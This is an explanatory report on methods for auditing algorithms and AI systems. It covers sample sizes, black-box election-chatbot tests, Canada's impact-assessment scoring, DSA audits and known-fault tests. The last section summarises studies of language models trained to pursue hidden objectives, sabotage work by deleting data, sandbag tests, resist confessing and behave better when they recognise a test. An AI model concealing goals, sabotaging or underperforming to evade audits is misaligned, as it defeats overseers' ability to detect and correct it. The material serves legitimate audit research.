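An audit that finds no difference may simply have been too small. Suppose a hiring tool selects 20 per cent of men and 16 per cent of women, which gives an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. The auditors want an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gap (the test's power), and they accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting a gap when none exists. With separate samples of men and women, the number they need in each group is:

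n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 1,450

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Even with a sample this size, one audit in five would miss the gap. With 200 people in each group, about four audits in five would find no significant difference for a tool that is exactly at the four-fifths line. Halving the gap to two percentage points raises the required sample to about 6,000 people per group.

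Auditors can considerably reduce the number of submissions they need by pairing them, which means submitting each application under both a man's and a woman's name. Suppose the tool selects both versions 15 per cent of the time, only the man's 5 per cent and only the woman's 1 per cent. The overall rates are still 20 and 16 per cent. But only the 6 per cent of pairs with different results provide information about the name's effect, and pairing removes most of the random variation between applicants. About 290 pairs are then enough, or 580 submissions instead of 2,900.

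These calculations also help in reading league tables. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six AI models about voting rules in ten US states. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89 per cent of the ordinary voter questions in English, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84 per cent. Each figure is based on 150 answers. If the answers were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the five-point gap would run from about −2 to +13 points. Chance could therefore explain the order of the top two, but hardly the 25-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

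### When no test fails

If a chatbot refuses all 300 independent dangerous requests, auditors can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for replaying 300 logged decisions. For other sample sizes, when no test fails, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

Le Merrer and colleagues give a tighter limit on the failure rate of 1 divided by the number of tests, or 0.33 per cent for 300 tests. This is too low for a 95 per cent bound, because a system that fails at that rate would still pass all 300 tests about 37 per cent of the time.

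A limit of 1 per cent may offer little reassurance. If people sent the chatbot a million such requests a day, it could fail almost 10,000 times daily. The auditors would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose auditors write ten requests and reword each one 30 times, giving 300 tests. If the chatbot responds the same way to every rewording of a request, only ten of those tests count as independent, and the limit rises to about 26 per cent.

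Above all, the limit applies only to inputs like those tested. If all the requests were in English and came in a single message, the result is weak evidence of how the system handles Welsh, or a user who argues for an hour. Random testing is also a poor way to find rare failures that an attacker would look for, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. Auditors should report a deliberate search for failures separately, since its success rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will encounter a failure.

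### Whether the tested system is the one people use

In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published a large test of AI answers about the US midterm elections. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 per cent of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

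NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface. Programmers use this interface to build their own products, and it may lack the consumer app's instructions and filters. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the website.

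Both statements could be true. Publishing the comparison would settle the matter, because "comparable" means little without error rates and sample sizes. To distinguish an error rate of one in three from one in four, auditors would need about 460 answers through each route, or possibly fewer if they put the same questions to both.

De la Fuente and colleagues disclosed that they, too, tested through developer interfaces, for five of the six models. They typed their questions into Meta's chatbot by hand. They asked each question once, from an account with no history, and chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute. On the ordinary voter questions in English, 12 per cent of the answers were inaccurate or outdated. This is close to Gardner's 13.9 per cent, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks, because any error from testing through developer interfaces could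 affect both studies.

Auditors also have to decide which questions to ask. The nonprofit took its wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which is better than inventing it, but people may write to a chatbot differently from how they type into a search box. Actual conversations about elections are hard to sample because they are rare. In *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic estimates that 0.51 per cent of US conversations in its consumer app concern elections or voting, and that in about 0.01 per cent the user asks whom or what to vote for. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about 50 on elections and perhaps one request for voting advice. Only Anthropic has the data to check these figures.

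A company can also change its system during a test. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting Facebook users a feed in reverse chronological order from September to December 2020. The control group kept the normal algorithm, and its feed contained 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed.

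During those months, however, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the normal feed, intended to limit misinformation after the presidential election. The 2023 study did not report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

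A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, the algorithmic feed scores about 59. If the emergency changes lowered that score by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, and the normal algorithm's advantage would be 22 per cent rather than 41. The true correction could be smaller, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the drop, or larger, if election misinformation surged at the same time. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

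The experiment is still good evidence about the feed Facebook ran in those three months, but not about Facebook's algorithm in general. Random assignment and a preregistered plan could not remove this limit, because the company had no duty to register its own changes. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a platform could deliberately improve its algorithm while researchers are studying it, although they don't accuse Meta of doing so.

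### Permission and legal risk

Black-box testing has a major practical advantage: outsiders can start without the owner's agreement. The tests also measure the combined effect of all the system's parts, including interactions that its engineers may not have noticed. Because the tests record what the system did to a test application, the owner can't change that result by keeping the code secret or describing it favorably.

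Black-box testing without permission can be illegal. Using French law as their example, Le Merrer and colleagues conclude that auditors risk prosecution, whatever they find, if neither the law nor the platform gives them the right to audit. Violating a site's terms of service can create this risk.

The choice of inputs affects how useful the findings are in court. Real people's résumés make a test more realistic, but a judge may reject the results if the auditors had no right to use the résumés. Invented inputs avoid this problem, but Le Merrer and colleagues expect evidence from a surrogate model built on them to carry little weight, and consider it better suited to whistleblowing. It is much easier to prove that a system broke a simple rule, such as by listing an expensive flight above a cheaper one.

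### Minimum conditions for relying on a black-box test

One documented failure refutes a claim that a system never fails, provided others can confirm that the record is genuine. Before relying on a test for a broader conclusion, such as a failure rate or a favourable opinion, a reader should check that the report contains all of the following.

| What the report should contain | What may be wrong without it |
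|---|---|
| The product, version, dates, language and route of access, with a comparison if the auditors didn't use the consumer version | The result may describe a system that nobody uses |
| The source of the inputs, and how they compare with real use | The failure rate may hold only for the auditors' own questions |
| The baseline, and why it fits the criterion | The same outputs could support the opposite verdict |
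| Results for repeated, identical inputs | Random variation may look like discrimination or personalisation |
| The smallest difference the test could reliably detect, and an interval around each result | "No difference" may mean too few cases |
| The number of independent cases and, if none failed, the highest failure rate they leave open | Rewordings of a few questions may pass for hundreds of tests |
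| For simulated users, evidence that the platform registered their actions | An action may seem to have no effect because the platform ignored it |
| Results under at least one other reasonable metric | The finding may depend on how the auditors chose to measure it |
| Any known changes to the system during the test, and a date for repeating it | The conclusion may already be out of date |

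## Impact assessment: what it can and cannot establish

An impact assessment can start while a system is still a proposal, early enough to ask whether anyone should build it, whereas code review and black-box testing need a system to examine. The organisation that wants the system usually writes the assessment. Meßmer and Degeling distinguish impact assessments from algorithm audits by scope, since an assessment tries to anticipate effects on society, while an audit tests a hypothesis on a dataset or on the system itself.

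Most assessments follow roughly the same five steps, shown here for the invented ranking tool.

| Step | What the software company might write | What an outside auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | The tool ranks applicants, and a recruiter decides | Logs of how often recruiters depart from the ranking |
| Identify the people affected | Applicants, including parents returning to work | Complaints from groups the company left out, such as applicants who use screen readers |
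| Rate likelihood and severity | Unfair rejection of returning parents is "unlikely" and "moderate" | How the company defines both words, and a paired test with and without a career gap |
| Choose mitigations | The tool will ignore career gaps | The setting in use, and the same paired test afterwards |
| Review | The company will look again in a year | Dated versions, and any change to the tool that followed |

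Much of the middle column consists of forecasts or promises. An auditor can check today whether recruiters actually make the decisions, but can't check the claim that unfair rejections are "unlikely" until somebody says how many would prove it wrong. If an auditor reports only that the company carried out an impact assessment, that report could be accurate even if every entry in the assessment is false.

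### How Canada turns answers into a level

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make, or help to make, administrative decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit or a work permit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Each answer carries a fixed number of points. The Government of Canada gives an example on the tool's source code page of a question that scores three points for "yes" and none for "no".

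Under the rules as of May 2026, the maximum scores are:

| Risk area | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Project | 22 |
| System | 17 |
| Algorithm | 15 |
| Decision | 8 |
| Impact | 52 |
| Data | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **169** |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, of which 10 are for consulting people and 67 for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. The level then follows in three steps:

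1. Divide the raw impact score by 169.
2. If the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of its maximum, deduct 15 per cent from the raw score. Otherwise leave it alone.
3. Read off the level: I up to 25 per cent, II from 26 to 50, III from 51 to 75, and IV from 76.

Suppose a benefits system has a raw score of 93 points, or 55 per cent, which puts it at level III. The department gets a 15 per cent deduction if it has at least 80 per cent of the 77 mitigation points. That threshold is 61.6 points, so a department with 62 gets the full deduction and one with 61 gets none. The rules don't specify whether the deduction is 15 per cent of the raw score, which would lower it to 46.8 per cent, or 15 percentage points, which would lower it to 40 per cent. Either way, the deduction moves the system down to level II.

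That fall matters because the level determines the safeguards. In the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, while at levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement. One additional mitigation point can therefore remove the requirement that a person make the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of later amendments, keeps this distinction but adds that people must take part in quality assurance at the lower levels and be able to override decisions. It also lets an assistant deputy minister approve a level II system, while a level III system needs approval from the head of the department.

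The deduction gives departments a reason to plan safeguards early, and a well-managed risk arguably deserves lighter rules. But a sudden drop at 80 per cent is a crude way to reward this, and it lets departments skip what may be the most important safeguard. A department with excellent privacy controls and audit trails could earn the deduction even if the main danger is that the system wrongly refuses disabled claimants.

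### Impact or paperwork?

The raw score measures several things besides impact. The impact area accounts for less than a third of the points, slightly fewer than the data area. A system with the maximum for impact and decision and zero for everything else would score 60 points, or 36 per cent, which is level II. No real project would score like that, since a system with such severe effects would almost certainly use personal data. Even so, the level is better understood as a rule for allocating safeguards than as an estimate of harm.

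The severity ratings are also vague. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) shows that officials rate the effects on rights, health and economic interests from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and explain their choice in their own words. Two careful officials could easily disagree about whether paying a benefit six weeks late has a moderate or a high impact. The questions about duration and reversibility are better because somebody could later show that an answer such as "impacts can last years" was wrong.

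When officials don't know the answer to a question, the instructions tell them to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for a mitigation question, but for a risk question it means that a department that hasn't investigated a danger can end up with a lower raw score than one that has. Some questions let officials answer "unsure" and ask for an explanation, which is more useful to an auditor than an unexplained zero.

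At the design stage, the department states whom it *will* consult. It has to complete the assessment again before the system goes into use, by which time those consultations should have taken place. But the same department provides the second set of answers, and it only has to be ready to supply documents on request. In *AI Governance on the Ground*, Kaye (2024) interviewed Benoit Deshaies, who oversees the tool at the Secretariat. He said that the assessments had improved over five years but acknowledged that their quality varies. Departments don't have to work with the Secretariat's team, and many early assessments came from IT staff, who may know little about law or human rights.

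A few points in an impact assessment can determine whether a system needs expert review. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage the recalculation of benefit claims give a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and level I. In an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool, the maximum raw score was 126 and the maximum mitigation score was 46. If the department used that version, its raw score was 24 per cent of the maximum, and its mitigation score, at 63 per cent, was too low to earn a deduction from the raw score. On those figures, one more "yes" worth three points would have put the system in level II. A level I system needs no review, but the Government of Canada's guide to peer review requires an expert review from level II upwards.

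An auditor should therefore recalculate the score, check how far it is from the nearest boundary, and concentrate on the answers that could move it across. If changing one severity rating by a single step would change the level, the auditor should examine the reason for that rating more closely than the other hundred answers.

The written answers may be more useful than the score. William Tao, a Canadian immigration lawyer who has criticised the process, told Kaye about an assessment of a tool that sorts work permit applications. The immigration department had published it with an analysis of the tool's effects by sex and age. From this, lawyers learned that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this by testing the tool, because they can't submit thousands of invented work permit applications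 to a government.

### Auditors and the platforms' risk assessments

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to fundamental rights, civic discourse and public health (Article 34), and to mitigate those risks (Article 35). It has no questionnaire or score. The yearly audits cover both duties, so auditors have to judge an assessment that the platform wrote.

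In February 2023, before any of these audits, Meßmer and Degeling predicted that auditors would check whether platforms had carried out and documented risk assessments, but not whether the assessments were valid. They were largely right. The DSA Observatory reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly limited themselves to checking that a formal process existed, that each risk had a listed mitigation, and that the paperwork broadly matched the Act's requirements. Most conclusions were positive or positive with comments, but auditors gave no opinion on these duties for four services under investigation.

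A platform must also assess risks before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer policies on when this duty applies. In these recommendations, no auditor named a particular feature that should have been assessed before launch. To do so, an auditor would have needed its own view of what makes an impact critical. An auditor can easily verify a policy on when to assess, but even a platform with a good policy can launch a harmful feature without applying it.

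FTI, which audited X, was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on these duties. It found gaps in X's analysis of how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affect systemic risks, all of which the Act requires platforms to consider. X said it had assessed data-related risks separately but did not produce the document.

FTI also criticised X's reasoning about its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X counted the policy only as a mitigation, but FTI expected it to also consider whether leaving the posts up creates a risk. An auditor working from a checklist of documents would not have raised this objection, because X had written the policy down and linked it to a risk.

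FTI's audit showed that X's analysis was incomplete, but even this audit did not establish how much harm X's content recommendations cause. The quality of an analysis does not establish how safe the platform is. X declined to implement FTI's recommendations, citing the European Commission's open investigation and the risk that the Commission would read the law differently.

The platforms' own reports gave auditors little to test. *Evaluating the First Systemic Risk and Audit Reports* (Jahangir, 2025) records a discussion in which Svea Windwehr of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described the reports as a compliance exercise. Magdalena Jóźwiak of the DSA Observatory thought the scarcity of data was deliberate. Hilary Ross of the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, called publication an important step. But Ross also noted that companies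 had used different methods and benchmarks, which makes their reports hard to compare, and had focused more on risks from content than on risks from product design.

Windwehr most wants guidance on mitigation, including how platforms must test a measure and what threshold counts as success. This seems the right priority because an auditor can test a claim that a new filter halves exposure to self-harm videos, whereas a forecast that a risk is low will always be open to argument.

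### Turning a risk into a testable scenario

Meßmer and Degeling wrote their method for auditors who want to go beyond procedure. The auditors first study the platform and assemble a group that includes users, researchers and representatives of the people at risk. They then write scenarios, measure what happens on the platform, and report the results in enough detail for others to repeat the work.

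"TikTok may harm mental health" is too broad to test. A scenario narrows it by answering five questions, as in an example that Meßmer and Degeling base on an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*:

- Who is affected? An individual user.
- What characterises this person? They are in their early twenties and in a personal crisis.
- What is the harm? They see an excessive number of videos that describe or show self-harm.
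- How is the platform involved? The recommender system of the "For You" feed selects the videos.
- What is the wider effect? The mental health crisis among young adults gets worse.

To make this an audit criterion, someone still has to define how many videos are excessive. An auditor might create pairs of simulated users, one of which lingers on sad videos while the other doesn't. The auditor might also decide in advance that the feed fails if more than 10 in every 1,000 recommended videos show or describe self-harm. If the lingering accounts receive 80 such videos per 1,000 and the others receive 5, the feed fails, and the comparison suggests that it responds to the user's apparent mood.

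The test would establish only exposure, the middle step of the scenario. Simulated users have no crisis that exposure could worsen, so showing that exposure leads to harm requires evidence about people, such as clinical research. The wider effect is even harder to establish because many other things influence young adults' mental health. But the test lets an auditor say which parts of the scenario rest on measurement and which on other people's research, and a platform can't satisfy the criterion with paperwork.

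A single risk can produce dozens of scenarios, so auditors must choose among them. A common approach multiplies a score for likelihood by a score for severity. Meßmer and Degeling reject this approach. They consider scoring something like a person's lost self-esteem too subjective and even "borderline cynical", and think nobody can objectively determine the likelihood of such harms. Instead, they sort scenarios into high and normal priority according to how many people the harm affects, whether anyone can reverse or remedy it, and what the platform already does about it. They don't include a low priority because the scenarios concern threats to fundamental rights.

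For example, a recommender system might promote a chemical as medicine to a young adult with mental health problems, who swallows it and is poisoned. This scenario gets high priority because the harm is irreversible, even though it may affect few people. Advertisements that make users feel insecure about their bodies get normal priority because users see the same body stereotypes in other media, but they could get high priority on a fashion platform.

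They are right to distrust multiplying likelihood by severity. On five-point scales, a rare death scores 1 × 5 = 5 and a frequent annoyance scores 5 × 2 = 10, but the scales don't justify treating the annoyance as twice as bad. But their own sorting also depends on judgement. A harm is no less serious because magazines cause it too, and another team could reasonably have put the advertisements in the high group. The objection to estimating likelihood is also weaker once a system is running, because auditors can then count how often users see the content. It seems best to measure exposure in numbers, describe severity in words, and publish the reasons for leaving scenarios out.

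### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to do much of this before relying on a system. The city developed a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications that might be incorrect or fraudulent for closer investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* described the project in a joint investigation published in June 2025. The city consulted experts, chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect, and kept nationality, sex and age out of the inputs.

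It also tested the model for bias on past cases. The first version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, even though it did not receive their nationality. The developers changed the weight of different cases in the training data, and the gap narrowed considerably. Up to this point, the assessment had worked well, because it had found a serious fault before the model affected any applicants and had led the city to change the model.

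In 2023, the city ran a pilot on real applications. The model was biased again, but against different groups. It wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants, and the city abandoned the project.

The earlier test may have been careful, but it measured how the model treated people in the historical records, and the city used the result to forecast how the model would treat new applicants. Those records came from past investigations, and the people officials chose to investigate may differ from applicants as a whole. A correction that balances errors among the people investigated can therefore unbalance them among new applicants. Chance could also explain part of the reversal, since a pilot of a few months produces a limited number of wrongly flagged people in each group.

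An auditor who examined Smart Check just before the pilot could have confirmed that the city had identified a risk, chosen a mitigation and shown that it worked on the available data. A favourable opinion on the assessment would have been fair, but extending it to the model would have given false assurance. This is good evidence for requiring a pilot with a pass mark set in advance, although a pilot also exposes real people to the errors it is meant to find. The city could reduce that risk by recording the model's flags without acting on them, but it would then need another way to find out which flags were right.

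The city had also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the project. Its members doubted that the city should use a model to look for suspicious applicants at all, and reweighting the data could not address that objection.

### What an assessment adds

The council's objection illustrates what impact assessment does better than the other two methods. It can address whether a city ought to treat welfare applicants as suspects, which a paired test cannot establish even if it shows that a model treats women and men alike. An assessment can also cover people who never use the system, such as the family of someone whose benefits stop, and record harms that a metric leaves out. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a face recognition model whose accuracy is allowed to differ by at most 10 per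 cent between groups. That limit does not measure the distress of people whom the system repeatedly fails to recognise, or the money they lose.

The same example shows a risk for anyone who writes an assessment. A measured impact is only an indirect indication of the underlying harm, and once a form contains a number, readers may stop asking about the harm it doesn't measure.

The organisation's control over scope is probably the most serious weakness. A company can assess its ranking tool's effect on applicants who finish the application and leave out those who give up halfway, even if everything in the document is true. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) offers a partial remedy by dividing the assessment process into components, including impacts, harms and redress, and exploring how each can fail. An auditor can compare this list with the organisation's own, but someone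 still has to notice any affected people missing from both.

When assessments overlap, it is harder to tell what each one covers. After pilots of a fundamental rights assessment in Dutch public bodies, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) received recommendations to clarify how that assessment relates to other impact, risk and compliance assessments. They also called for better coordination where several municipalities use the same algorithm. Municipalities could save work by sharing an assessment, but they can safely reuse only the description of the software. A town with more migrants, or with fewer staff to check the results, needs its own account of who could be harmed.

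### Does the process change decisions?

Defenders of impact assessment can accept most of these criticisms. They value the work of producing the document more than the document itself, because engineers have to talk to lawyers and to the people affected while the design can still change. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* argues from a trial in British health care that these assessments help turn principles into practice. Canadian officials told Kaye that assessments improve when departments bring in staff from several disciplines.

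This is plausible, but better assessments do not necessarily lead to better decisions. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review that covers health, environmental and regulatory assessments, found several studies in which the assessment came after the key decisions, too late to influence them. In one, decision-makers never received some of the results because the assessors had not finished in time. The review also cites research in which starting early and using outside consultants improved officials' understanding of cause and effect.

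*The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) studies a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California, and treats what organisations do with the evidence as the most important question. Amsterdam changed its model because of the bias test and ended the project because of the pilot's results, but it ran the pilot despite the Participation Council's opposition. Measured errors influenced the city more than an objection to the system's purpose did, which is some evidence against the claim that assessment is especially good at questioning purpose. But this is only one city, and the council's doubts may have made officials more willing to stop when the results were poor.

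Auditors can gather better evidence on this point, with little extra work, by comparing two versions of the assessment. Canadian departments complete it once at the design stage and again before the system goes into use, but the Secretariat asks them to publish only the second version as the final result. An auditor should ask for both and trace each changed answer to a change in the system. If a severity rating fell from "high" to "moderate" because the department added a human check, the logs should show people making that check. If the rating fell and nothing else changed, the department revised only its description of the risk.

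## Testing audit methods on known faults

An audit report that finds no fault doesn't show whether the system is sound or the auditors missed something. A known-fault test is the most direct way to measure how often a method misses faults. Organisers give auditors a mix of faulty and sound systems without telling them which are which. They then calculate the share of faulty systems the auditors flag (the detection rate) and the share of sound systems flagged by mistake (the false-alarm rate).

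Suppose organisers make 20 copies of the invented ranking tool. Five mark down women's names, five deduct points for career gaps, and ten have neither fault. Auditors who run paired tests on names should catch the first five but miss the next five, because both applications in a pair have the same career gap. Organisers should report a detection rate for each fault, since the overall rate of 50 per cent would hide this difference.

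Most of the published tests discussed here use language models, because a developer can train a fault into a copy of a model.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an early test of this kind. Developers often train a language model by having a second model score its answers, and these scoring models make errors. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring models would reward, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

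*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful teams searched the training data, prompted the model in unusual ways, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can label.

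This is some evidence that deeper access helps, but only one team went without it. The teams with deeper access got both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell which of them mattered. None of the teams examined a sound model, so we also don't know how often they would have raised a false alarm.

### Two tests that included sound models

Later organisers added sound models, with very different results.

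| | Faulty models found | Sound models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, overt sabotage | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| UK AI Security Institute, concealed ability, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| The same models, second phase | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

In the first test, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and a human auditor had two hours to judge the results. The auditor identified all five models correctly.

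The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations had usually described the sabotage correctly, but this evidence was lost when it averaged scores across thousands of conversations. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An outside auditor who receives only a company's averages could miss the same kind of evidence.

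Two of the five models in the British test were "sandbagging", meaning they performed below their real ability on some tests. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had one team prepare the models and another investigate them. The preparers also gave some models harmless but odd habits, such as switching languages. In the first phase, the investigators concluded that only one model was fit for release, and it was one of the faulty ones. In the second phase, they could also train the models. This exposed the faulty model they had missed, but they lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other.

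The British test was harder, which probably explains much of the contrast. Its preparers were trying to defeat the investigators, whereas Anthropic's saboteurs made no attempt to hide. Both tests are also very small. A method that catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in 20, and one that flags half of all sound models would clear two out of two one time in four. Taylor and colleagues say their numbers are too small to estimate detection rates.

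### Which tools helped in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger collection of 56 models, all versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each one in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to disclose it.

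The auditor was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour in each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model that wrote varied passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
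| A second model that set up prompts for the target to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model that wrote openings the target's answers had to follow | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| "Honesty steering", a change to the target's internal activity meant to make it more truthful | 22.3% |

The last two made the agent worse, although both can produce relevant evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and offer three explanations. First, agents neglect useful tools. In two thirds of runs, they never used the tool that required them to write their own passages for the target to continue. Second, agents follow false leads, such as when models under honesty steering admitted to faults they did not have, which happened often. Third, agents misread good evidence. The Petri summaries accurately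 described a model that grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents mistook this for flattery.

A vendor's demonstration that a tool reveals planted faults is weak evidence that auditors will find more faults when they use it. A test of that has to cover the auditors' whole investigation.

How the researchers planted and concealed the behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat. This makes it hard to interpret a single figure, such as the 7 out of 10 planted behaviours that an earlier agent found in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Haiku 4.5 is also well behind the best models of late 2026, and stronger agents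 may use the same tools better.

AuditBench doesn't measure a false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. The agent always makes ten guesses, so it would also guess ten faults in a sound model. An auditor therefore can't quote the 58 per cent as the chance that an audit reaches the right verdict.

### What a clean result means

To interpret a clean result, a reader needs the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and some idea of how common the fault is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems have a fault. The table compares two methods that each wrongly flag 10 per cent of sound systems, but one finds 80 per cent of the faults and the other finds 30 per cent.

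| | Finds 80% | Finds 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty systems flagged | 80 | 30 |
| Faulty systems with a clean result | 20 | 70 |
| Sound systems flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Sound systems with a clean result | 810 | 810 |
| **Chance of a fault after a clean result** | 20 ÷ 830 = **2.4%** | 70 ÷ 880 = **8.0%** |
| **Chance of a fault after an unfavourable result** | 80 ÷ 170 = **47%** | 30 ÷ 120 = **25%** |

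In general, if *p* is the share of systems with the fault, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate:

chance of a fault after a clean result = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

A clean result from the weaker method lowers the chance of a fault only from 10 per cent before the audit to 8 per cent, so the audit has added very little information. If a method flagged faulty and sound systems equally often, a clean result would leave the chance at 10 per cent, however much work the auditors did.

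The meaning of a result also depends on how common the fault is. If half of all systems had it, a clean result would leave an 18 per cent chance of the fault with the stronger method and 44 per cent with the weaker one. Auditors rarely know how common a fault is, so they could report this chance under a low and a high assumption and let readers choose. The table also shows that an unfavourable result from a fairly good method can be wrong more often than right, which is a reason to confirm it before anyone cancels a contract.

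A second method helps if it misses different faults. If two methods each have 80 per cent detection and 10 per cent false alarms, and their errors are independent, two clean results reduce the chance of a fault to about 0.5 per cent. If the methods always make the same errors, the chance stays at 2.4 per cent. In AuditBench, agents with ordinary chat detected excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 runs, and agents with the Petri summaries did so in 41. For a hidden concern with animal welfare, the chat agents did better, with 60 detections to 37. Using both approaches would therefore cover more faults than repeating either. It would also raise more false alarms, since two independent methods at 10 per cent each would flag 19 per cent of sound systems at least once.

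### How much access do auditors need?

Two papers appear to disagree about how much access auditors need. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors should have access to the model's internals, so that they can attack it more effectively and retrain it, and to documents about how the company built it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum. It treats an audit as a hypothesis test, so any deeper access should depend on what evidence could settle the hypothesis.

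These positions are compatible, since access can be necessary without being sufficient. The practical disagreement is over how often auditors need more, and the known-fault tests have produced mixed evidence on this.

The most successful tools in AuditBench were black-box. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly on those with the stronger training against confessing. The black-box tools still relied on more access than the public usually gets, since an ordinary chat window doesn't let users write the opening of the model's answer. The agents also didn't have the training data, so the results don't measure what that would have added.

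The British test supports Casper and colleagues more clearly. Prompting and reading transcripts failed badly, and the investigators caught one sandbagging model only once they could train it. But they already had access to the models' internals in the first phase. One technique that used this access would have improved their predictions somewhat, but they didn't trust it enough to rely on it. Deeper access is much less useful if nobody has established how often the methods it allows are right.

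Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system behaves in practice is hard to accept for a model that can recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo Research (2026) gives this problem as a reason for outside evaluators to see inside models. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from such access, but the problem is real, because more test questions don't help if the model recognises all of them as tests.

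A sensible rule is to match the auditor's access to the claim being tested. One bad output can refute "this chatbot never gives medical doses", but testing "this model has no hidden objective" requires access to the model's internals and training data, and enough time to use them. In the X code audit, reading the code was the practical way to check whether a political label affected recommendations. Brundage and colleagues similarly want access to be proportional to the audit's scope and its assurance level, meaning how much confidence its conclusion is meant to warrant.

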